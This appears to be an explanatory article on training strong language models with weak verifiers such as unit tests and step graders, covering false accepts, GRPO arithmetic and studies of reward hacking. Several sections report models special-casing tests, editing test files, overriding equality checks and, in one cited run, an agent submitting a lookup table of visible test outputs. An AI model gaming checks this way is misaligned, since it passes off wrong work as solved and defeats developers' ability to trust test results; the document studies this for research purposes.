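# Strong AI models gaming unit tests and process reward models used as weak verifiers

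## Training a strong model on the judgement of a weaker checker

A weak verifier is an automatic checker that grades the work of an AI model more capable than the checker. Developers of large language models train them on automatic verdicts because people cannot grade answers as fast as training produces them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, describes a training run that sampled 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all.

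The model being trained is called the student, or the policy when the method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then shifts towards the ones that scored well. The checker can be a set of tests for a program or a second model that grades reasoning. Both kinds make mistakes, and because training uses only the checker's verdicts, wrong work that passes earns the same reward as right work. Some of that wrong work is ordinary error that the checker misses. Researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking, when the work fits the checker much better than it fits the task.

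### A task with three tests

A unit test runs a program on one fixed input and compares the output with an expected output written beforehand. Suppose the task is to take a list of whole numbers and return the same numbers without repeats, in any order, and that it comes with three tests.

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [4, 4, 7] | [4, 7] |
| [2, 2, 2] | [2] |
| [1, 5] | [1, 5] |

A program passes if all three outputs match exactly. A student that attempts the task four times might produce the four programs below.

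| | Program solves the task | Program does not solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass it** | True accept: keeps the first copy of every number | **False accept**: drops a number only if it equals the number just before it |
| **Tests fail it** | **False reject**: removes every repeat, returns the largest number first | True reject: returns the list unchanged |

The program that compares neighbours is an honest attempt. It works whenever repeats stand side by side, as they do in all the tests, and it breaks on [4, 7, 4], which comes back unchanged. A false accept is wrong work of this sort that the checker passes. A false reject is correct work that the checker fails: the largest-first program does what the task asks, since any order will do, but it turns [4, 4, 7] into [7, 4] and the comparison fails. (A student could also special-case the tests, by storing the three expected outputs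 and returning them on sight.)

The student's proxy score, which the checker gives, is the share of programs in the top row. Its true score, which a correct judgement would give, is the share in the left-hand column. Both are 50% here even though two of the four verdicts are wrong, so matching scores are poor evidence that a checker is sound.

### Small models in place of human overseers

Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Much of the interest in weak supervision comes from the worry that raters may be unable to do this for stronger models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

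This is hard to study directly because if the overseers cannot tell whether the strong model's answers are right, the experimenters probably cannot either, and then nobody can measure how well the training worked. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this problem by using a weaker overseer. A small language model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system, on tasks whose correct answers the experimenters already know. The setup works with any pair of models, and it is quick because it needs no human raters.

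The procedure begins with a small model, which the experimenters train on correct answers and then use to label fresh examples. Its labels contain the errors one would expect from a small model. They train the large model on those labels, errors included. Separately they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it can do under full supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the weakly supervised student between the other two:

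PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (fully supervised accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the task is to judge whether programs are correct. The small model is right on 60% of them, the large model trained on its labels is right on 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels is right on 90%. PGR is then 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the large model trained on weak labels only matched the small model, and 1 if it did as well as it does with correct labels. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically found that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2.

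A student could outperform its supervisor, the argument goes, because a large model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text. A model that can write complicated code presumably also has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor's labels then only need to bring out this ability, and even flawed labels may be enough for that.

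Burns and colleagues name two ways their set-up differs from the case it imitates. First, future models will probably have learned a lot about how humans behave, which would make a human overseer's mistakes easy to copy, whereas a large model today may have learned little about a small model's mistakes. Second, the pretraining text contains examples of human-level performance on the tasks in the experiment, but it might contain none of superhuman performance, which could make superhuman ability harder to elicit. Both differences probably make the results look better than they would in the future case.

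The small model's labels are label-based supervision, where the verdict comes from a weaker judge or from a grader trained on such a judge's verdicts. The three tests for the duplicates task are tool-based supervision, where the verdict comes from running a tool.

### How a verdict enters training

The simplest method is imitation, which the original weak-to-strong experiments used. The weak supervisor labels each example, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) makes the strong model more likely to give the same label. For the duplicates task, a small model would read the four programs and mark each one right or wrong, and the large model would be trained to reproduce all the marks, including the mistaken ones.

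In selection, the checker evaluates the student's own answers. In best-of-n, the student writes n answers to a question and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. This does not change the student. Developers can also fine-tune the student on the answers that pass, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With the four programs, this method would keep the first-copy program and the neighbour-comparing program, and half of the training set would be wrong.

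Training results depend on which version of the student wrote the answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, compared fine-tuning on passing answers from the original student with fine-tuning on passing answers from the current student, sampled throughout training. The two methods performed similarly early on, but sampling from the current student did clearly better later. However, it also keeps giving the checker answers unlike those its makers had when they built it, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old learned grader may no longer be good enough for the current student.

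Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because failed answers count too: the student moves away from them. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method now in widest use for reasoning tasks, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of the field. The student writes a group of answers to one question, the checker scores them, and each answer receives an advantage:

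advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If the four programs form the group, and passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation (calculated by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does). The first-copy program and the neighbour-comparing program each get an advantage of +1. The largest-first program and the one that returns the list unchanged each get −1. The update then raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. The student becomes more likely to compare neighbours, which is wrong, and less likely to return the largest number first, which was fine.

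Under this formula, if every answer in the group passes, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the group, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out. A student that had settled on comparing neighbours would therefore get no corrective signal from these tests. A pass earns a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group pass. If the neighbour-comparing program were the only one of the four to pass, its advantage would be about 1.7. In a group of sixteen, the size *DeepSeek-R1* reports, a lone pass gets about 3.9. On problems too hard for the student to solve honestly, an occasional false accept is therefore reinforced as strongly as the method allows.

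GRPO as first published caps the size of each update and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Such penalties are a standard guard against fitting the checker too closely, but according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, many implementations leave this one out.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these methods on one small model, Mistral-7B, and one set of grade-school word problems. The model began at 77.9% correct. Fine-tuning on passing answers raised accuracy to 79.0%, reinforcement learning on a learned grader of whole answers to 81.8%, and reinforcement learning on a grader of individual steps to 84.1%. When the step grader also picked among many sampled answers, accuracy reached 89.1%. Training with an imperfect checker can therefore improve a model considerably.

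### Graders of reasoning steps

Tests and answer keys require problems with known answers, and they usually give a single result at the end of a long piece of work. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits as the reason for learned graders. An outcome reward model scores a whole answer, while a process reward model (PRM), or step grader, scores every step. A PRM is typically a language model trained to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that produces a number.

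Here is a chain of reasoning that might lie behind the neighbour-comparing program, with scores that a fairly good step grader could give:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| A repeat is a number that has already appeared in the list. | 0.9 |
| So a number is a repeat if it equals the one just before it. | 0.3 |
| Go through the list and leave out the repeats. | 0.8 |
| Return what remains. | 0.9 |

To learn such scores, the grader needs examples of labelled steps. People can supply the labels, but the work is slow and expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). Its makers drew most of the solutions from the wrong answers that the current grader scored highest, so that annotators spent their time where the grader was weakest.

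*Math-Shepherd* replaced the human annotators with an automatic procedure. To label a step, a model called the completer finishes the solution from that step several times (eight in the paper's experiments). The "soft" label is the fraction of final answers that are correct, such as 3/8, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one is correct. Only the final answers need checking, so labelling takes computing time but no human effort.

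However, the calculation measures the completer's chance of finishing correctly from that point, and *SCAN* (2025) stresses that this can differ greatly from whether the step is correct. A capable completer may recover from a wrong step, and a poor one may fail after a good step. The hard label is especially likely to accept wrong steps. If a completer recovers from a certain mistake only one time in ten, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time, and the mistake will be marked as correct. Using the three tests for the duplicates task as the answer key would make the labels even less reliable, since a completion could follow the neighbour rule to the end and pass.

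*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares graders trained on three sources of labels: human marks, the marks of a large language model acting as judge, and estimates from completions. The score measures how well each grader located the first wrong step in a solution, combining accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The grader trained on human marks scored 56.5, the one trained on the judge's marks 46.5, and the one trained on completions 40.1, although the human set was less than a third the size of the others. The human marks covered a different collection of solutions, which may explain part of their lead. The comparison between the judge and the completions is cleaner because both sets of labels covered the same 860,000 samples.

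When the same graders picked the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with completions at 65.9%, the judge at 65.3% and human marks at 64.9%. The spread is only one percentage point, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers beat all three. The reversal is still a warning that picking correct answers and spotting faulty steps are separate skills, so a test of one may not measure the other.

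Labels are still noisy. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), human inspectors corrected 46 of the 450 step labels they checked. A tool can do the labelling when the reasoning is formal enough, but most reasoning is hard to translate into formal logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turned each step into a separate logical inference and used Z3, a logic solver, to check its validity.

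Selection and training also require combining the step scores into one, and the rule for combining them affects which solutions score well. For the chain above, the last score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.3 and the sum is 2.9. Taking the last score ignores the faulty step. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its worst step, which suits a grader whose scores estimate whether each step is correct, and *Math-Shepherd* used it to rank answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works better for graders trained on completions. Each of those graders' scores predicts the final result, and the last prediction is based on the whole solution.

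The sum causes a different problem, because it depends on the chain's length. Adding three harmless remarks worth 0.9 each to the faulty chain raises the sum from 2.9 to 5.6 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. Reinforcement learning conventionally sums rewards over time, so developers get this rule by default. The step-grading version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also uses a sum, but it normalises the scores first, so a below-average step lowers the total. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained students on the same step grader under both rules. Training collapsed almost immediately with the sum, while students trained with the minimum reached accuracy comparable to training on answer keys in about 30% as many training steps.

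### Why checking looks easier than solving

Burns and colleagues observe that many proposals for overseeing strong models rely on evaluation being easier than generation. If it is, a supervisor that could never have produced an answer may still be able to judge it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but confirming them takes one multiplication.

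Weak checkers appear to do best when they can use tools. A small model that judges programs by reading them will make mistakes once the programs become too intricate for it to follow. A computer can run a program exactly as written however intricate it is, so that part of the check does not degrade as the student improves. DeepSeek's developers also preferred tools because they considered them harder to game. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks, including test cases for programs, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* kept learned graders out of its reasoning tasks because they had proved open to reward hacking in large training runs.

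The analogy with factoring is weaker than it looks. One multiplication shows whether the factors are right, but a program for the duplicates task must work on every possible list, and the tests cover only three. Whoever wrote the tests had to think of inputs on which a plausible program would fail, which takes some of the same understanding as writing the program. A supervisor who never considers that repeats might not be adjacent will leave out [4, 7, 4], and running the other three tests exactly will not make up for the omission.

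## Honest mistakes that weak tests accept

A natural false accept is an honest but wrong attempt that passes because no test covers its error. The neighbour-comparing program is one, and others pass the same three tests. The program below contains a common beginner's mistake. It goes through the list position by position, and whenever the number there occurs more than once, it deletes the first copy. Each deletion shortens the list while the loop is still running, so the loop can end too early.

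| Input | Program returns | Solves the task? | Among the three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 4, 7] | [4, 7] | yes | yes |
| [2, 2, 2] | [2] | yes | yes |
| [1, 5] | [1, 5] | yes | yes |
| [4, 7, 4] | [7, 4] | yes | no |
| [2, 2, 2, 2] | [2, 2] | **no** | no |

A new test on [4, 7, 4] that allowed either order would catch the neighbour-comparing program but not this one.

Nothing in this code depends on the tests. The student could have written the same program for any other three tests, and in many training set-ups it never sees them. A program that special-cases the tests contains code that is there only because of those tests. A reader can therefore tell an honest mistake from gaming by looking at the code, without guessing what the student intended.

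Natural false accepts also recur because the test suite is fixed. The loop-deleting program earns full reward every time the student writes it, whereas random checker errors tend to average out over many attempts.

### How often real suites accept wrong work

Early measurements came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, has fewer than ten tests per task on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates many more. ChatGPT writes some difficult inputs for each task, the tool varies them to produce hundreds of others, and a program fails if its output differs from that of a reference solution. With about 80 times as many tests, the pass rates of 26 models fell. The largest drop was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts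 each model had per task.

EvalPlus exposed a similar error, among others. ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its program sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's own inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Training tasks for coding agents often come from real software projects, where tests have much more behaviour to cover. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch is accepted if it passes hidden tests from the original human fix.

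*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these test suites can accept a wrong patch. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches designed to be incorrect and still pass. At least one succeeded on 14 tasks, about 28.5%. The model succeeded on nine of these in the first round of attempts and on the other five in two further rounds, when it could use the logs of its failures. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result, or 25%.

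Both samples are small, and the first covers only two of SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects. Since Claude wrote the wrong patches on request, the figures measure how many test suites have a gap that a capable model can find. The share of honest attempts that are wrong but still pass could be much lower.

Rajan tried to connect the two by examining 134 public submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, pass rates averaged 14 points higher on the tasks with weak suites. This could happen because weak suites accept honest errors, but also because those tasks are easier in ways the ratings don't capture. All 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, so having many submissions does little to distinguish between these explanations.

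Rajan also cites a much higher figure as pointing the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited. This figure does not estimate how often tests accept wrong work. The audit covered only 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Most of the flaws also cause tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that the task never specifies, and in 18.8% they check for features that it never requests. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

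OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), does have a category for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, a more demanding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Human reviewers named low-coverage tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a separate review by AI agents under human supervision put the share at 4.1%. Both reviews looked only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed weak tests in the other tasks.

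Patches that agents submitted in earnest give a more direct estimate. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and re-evaluated patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a similar rate in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. They collected 1,854 different passing patches from Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a patch as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something that had worked. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong, including one for the data library pandas that ignored an option the caller can set.

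This estimate may be too low, because the rule misses patches that break nothing but leave the fix unfinished, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. It may also be too high, because when two of the paper's authors checked 15 of the supposed false accepts without knowing the verdicts, one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. Together, this estimate and the *SWE-ABS* result suggest that about a fifth to a quarter of passing patches in these collections are wrong.

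### Training on a weak suite and on a stronger one

Auditing a test suite does not show what happens to a student model trained on it. Rajan called for a direct test, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reported one. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main measurements and decision rules before collecting the data.

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. EvalPlus supplies roughly 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of the exercises for 400 steps of GRPO. The reward came from the original tests in one arm and from the extra tests alone in the other. The arms used the same exercises, settings and computing budget, with five runs in each. Zhang then used extra tests to score both arms on 292 unseen tasks (128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval). Zhang repeated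 the procedure with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

The Qwen students trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on unseen tasks. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the students' later performance.

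Still, training raised scores on unseen tasks by only about two points in either arm, so a loss at the bound of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The Llama results were also noisier, and on MBPP tasks alone they were consistent with a loss of 1.5 points.

Zhang could predict which exercises would produce the most false accepts. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang calculated what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Ranking the exercises by this fraction gave nearly the same order as ranking them by false accepts during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

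A correct program can fail the extra tests because some of those tests are faulty. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the extra tests require 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1, and nearly half of the exercise's extra tests require a wrong answer. Another exercise specifies whole-number inputs, but its extra tests include decimals. Some correct programs failed because they were too slow for the larger inputs.

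To separate such cases from real errors, Zhang classified all 2,821 programs in the Qwen runs that had earned reward and failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were really wrong. Because the programs cluster on a few exercises, the uncertainty is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The estimate had begun at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. All three models gave broadly similar results:

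| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | deepseek-coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit before training and false accepts during it | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-accept share on flagged exercises minus share on the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Apparent false accepts that were really wrong | 47.57% of 2,821 | 45.37% of 2,151 | 62.78% of 2,176 |

The Llama figure in the last row had the least thorough audit, and some of the failures it includes came from code that would not run.

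The faults also complicate the comparison between the arms, because the stronger suite wrongly rejected some correct work. The experiment therefore compared a reward with many false accepts against one with fewer false accepts and some false rejects. A suite with fewer faults might have helped more. The experiment also used the same kind of test to score the unseen tasks, which should, if anything, have favoured the students trained on the extra tests.

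### Whether training taught new errors

Zhang attributes the small effect to the weak suite rewarding mistakes the student already made, not teaching it new ones. If the student had been learning to exploit the gaps in the tests, false accepts should have made up a growing share of its passes. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder.

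The untrained models provide further evidence that these mistakes were honest. Zhang sampled new programs from all three models, as they were before training, for the 11 exercises with the most persistent false accepts. On 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. (Other ways of pooling the samples gave 7 or 10.) The students also had not settled on one trick. On the exercise with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 programs that were really wrong differed from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found none.

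GRPO's scoring partly explains this, because it gives a correct program and a false accept in the same group equal advantages, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. But when every passing program in a group is a false accept, all the positive advantage goes to wrong code. This happened in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model. These groups pushed the student towards wrong programs, but false accepts did not grow measurably within 400 steps.

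To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained deepseek-coder and Llama again for 800 steps, with three runs per arm. None of the 12 runs showed a significant rise in the share of groups whose only passes were false accepts. This is fairly strong evidence against such a rise for deepseek-coder, but the Llama test was weak and would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

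The evidence supports Zhang's claim that training introduced no new kinds of error, but the old errors persisted. The share of programs passing the original tests rose in all 15 main runs, so where false accepts stayed a constant share of the passes, the student must have written slightly more of them per hundred attempts. Training seems to have reinforced existing mistakes about as much as it reinforced correct solutions.

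There is also slight evidence of damage on particular tasks. On 47 unseen exercises that the audit flagged as having weak tests, the Qwen students trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, while there was no real difference on the other 81. However, Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five exercises account for 60% of the gap, and the difference was reversed for deepseek-coder. The result justifies little more than repeating the experiment with more tasks.

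### Larger students and longer tasks

The students have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable student might make fewer honest mistakes. Zhang's figures for two much larger models show no obvious drop. On MBPP, 15.0% of the passing programs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.6% of those from MiMo-v2.5-Pro failed the extra tests, compared with 15.3% for the untrained Qwen student. These counts include correct programs that faulty extra tests reject, and such programs may make up a larger share of these failures for a stronger model. The larger models could therefore have a lower rate of real errors despite the similar totals.

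The SWE-Gym study extends the training result to a 9-billion-parameter student and to real software projects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks, then repeated the training with new tests added to 143 of them. Reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. Most of that drop came from stricter scoring. When the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the first runs, reward on the same tasks fell by about as much. In the two pairs of runs that the researchers could compare, students trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than students trained without them would have.

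The rate of false accepts stayed steady in those runs. When the first set of students trained without the new tests, those tests would have rejected about 19% of their passing patches throughout training. Adding the new tests changed scores on held-out tasks by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, both within the variation between runs. Training on audited tasks, with those whose tests rejected correct fixes removed or repaired, raised the two scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. In this set-up, false rejects seem to have done more harm than false accepts.

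That comparison is tentative because the new tests caught only about a quarter of the false accepts, so most of them were still rewarded. The held-out benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so they could not have shown whether the student was writing fewer of them. The paper cites a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, that did report a gain from stronger tests, though in single runs. Arctic-SWE changed the reward much more, applying stronger tests to 4,889 tasks whose original tests it had found too loose.

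Neither experiment gave a student much opportunity to discover rare errors. In the SWE-Gym runs, each task came up only two or three times, with eight attempts each time. Zhang's MBPP runs were longer, but a short exercise has few ways to be wrong and still pass, while a large project has many more. A stronger student with more attempts could find a mistake that passes the tests and that it almost never made before training, and GRPO reinforces such rare passes most strongly.

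## Programs written to satisfy the tests instead of the task

A student that can see or guess its tests can write a program to pass them instead of solving the task. In special-casing, the code returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs without solving the task. Overfitting to visible tests includes special-casing, but also covers programs that store no answers and rely on something peculiar to the tests, such as a file name or the shape of the sample inputs. Tampering means changing the tests or the scoring instead of the solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding rewards from the team that develops the Qwen models, lists edits to expected outputs under tampering, along with edits that make the system skip a test.

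Each of these would earn full marks on the duplicates task:

| What the student does | Kind | Tests passed | Output for [5, 5, 8, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the three tested lists with their expected outputs, and returns any other list unchanged | Special-casing | 3 of 3 | [5, 5, 8, 9] |
| Returns the first number, and the last one too if it differs | Overfitting to visible tests | 3 of 3 | [5, 9] |
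| Returns every list unchanged, and edits the tests to expect that | Tampering | 3 of 3 | [5, 5, 8, 9] |

The right answer is [5, 8, 9], which even the neighbour-comparing program returns. The first-and-last program passes only because no test list contains any number other than its first and last. Nothing in the task suggests looking at the ends of the list, though someone who had not seen the tests might take the program for a very poor honest attempt.

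### Hard cases

A lookup table can be the right solution if it covers every input that the specification allows. For example, if the task is to give the number of days in a month of an ordinary year, a table with twelve entries solves it completely. If the tests cover only January, February and April, a table of just those three months is special-casing.

Extra branches are harder to judge. Suppose a student's program should remove duplicates from a list but removes only one surplus copy of each repeated number. It turns [2, 2, 2] into [2, 2] and fails that test, so the student adds a line that returns [2] for that exact input. Most of the program is an honest attempt, but the added line hides a known bug, which the input [3, 3, 3] would expose. A branch for the empty list would be good practice, because it handles a real case that the general method might miss.

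A branch of this kind can even be harmless, as in the largest-first program, which solves the task but fails two tests that require a particular order. If the student adds stored answers for those two lists, the program passes and is still correct on every input. This is not special-casing by the definition above, because the program solves the task. But training would still reward the student for storing test answers, and on another task the same habit could hide a real error.

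The student's choice is harder when a test is wrong. Suppose a fourth test expects [3, 3] to come back unchanged. A student that returns [3, 3] has followed the test instead of the task. Programmers often use tests to interpret a vague specification, so following one can be reasonable, but here the specification is clear. Writing in 2025 about cheating on AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended. By that standard, it does not matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood that the solution was unwelcome. The standard works for measurement, because an unintended solution makes a score unreliable whatever its cause, but it is little help in predicting how the model would act under clearer instructions.

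### How reinforcement learning makes a trick a habit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the student already writes, so the student must special-case the tests at least once. This is likely in a large run. If a student does it once in a million attempts, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with more than five million answers, would contain about five examples.

The trick then earns the full reward. On a task the student cannot solve honestly, it may be the only pass in its group. GRPO reinforces a pass most strongly when it is the only one, and the student can then learn nothing but the trick from that task.

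Even when the student can solve the task, training still favors special-casing the tests if doing so passes more reliably than genuine attempts. Suppose that five of ten attempts are genuine, of which three pass, and that the other five special-case the tests and all pass. The group's mean reward is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so a pass has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure has an advantage of −2. The average advantage is +0.5 for the special-cased programs and −0.5 for the genuine ones, so the update moves the student away from genuine attempts, although most of them were correct.

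A trick also carries over from one task to another. Storing the expected outputs works wherever the student can see the tests, so rewards from thousands of unrelated tasks all strengthen the same behaviour. An honest mistake such as comparing neighbours earns rewards on the duplicates task and few others. This may partly explain why honest false accepts did not grow in Zhang's experiments, where each mistake was specific to its exercise and rewarding one did little to reinforce others.

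### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models write code to satisfy the tests instead of the task, using tasks that a model should not be able to pass honestly. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. The "one-off" version makes one expected output wrong. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different result. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task that the original human fix or an empty patch could still pass.

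The models could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. A pass therefore meant the model had disobeyed its instructions, so the pass rate served as a cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

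Some passes on the one-off version could come from a model that trusted the test over the description. However, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased the altered test, which is hard to explain as an honest reading of what the user wanted. That explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, since an ordinary function cannot return two different outputs for the same input. Zhong and colleagues found that models passed anyway by editing the tests, replacing the comparison so that any output counted as equal, keeping a hidden record of earlier calls so they could answer the same input differently, or special-casing the test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

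The rates depend heavily on the set-up:

| Change to the set-up | Effect on cheating in conflicting tasks |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to flag the task for a human and stop, SWE-bench | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
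| Several submissions instead of one, SWE-bench | The average over all models rises from 33% to 38% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped the models from editing them, though the models could still write code that special-cased the tests. An exit option greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating, which suggests that much of it came from being made to continue after honest attempts had failed. Training runs also push models to continue, since they usually offer no reward for reporting a faulty test.

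### The gap between visible and held-out tests

ImpossibleBench detects cheating only where someone has planted a contradiction. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an agent's scores on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a data-format parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would check both in one query.

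The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. This gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

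The clearest case of special-casing came from a task to build a compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their outputs, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The run involved no training, but training with those tests as the reward would also have favoured the table.

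Such cases were rare, and most of the gap came from features that did not work together. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and this code failed when a query combined features. One such program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap" but do not regard this failure as deliberate. It is closer to a natural false accept on a large scale. That would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps, because they were less able to make the features work together. Visible tests for combinations of features reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points.

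### Whether training alone teaches the tricks

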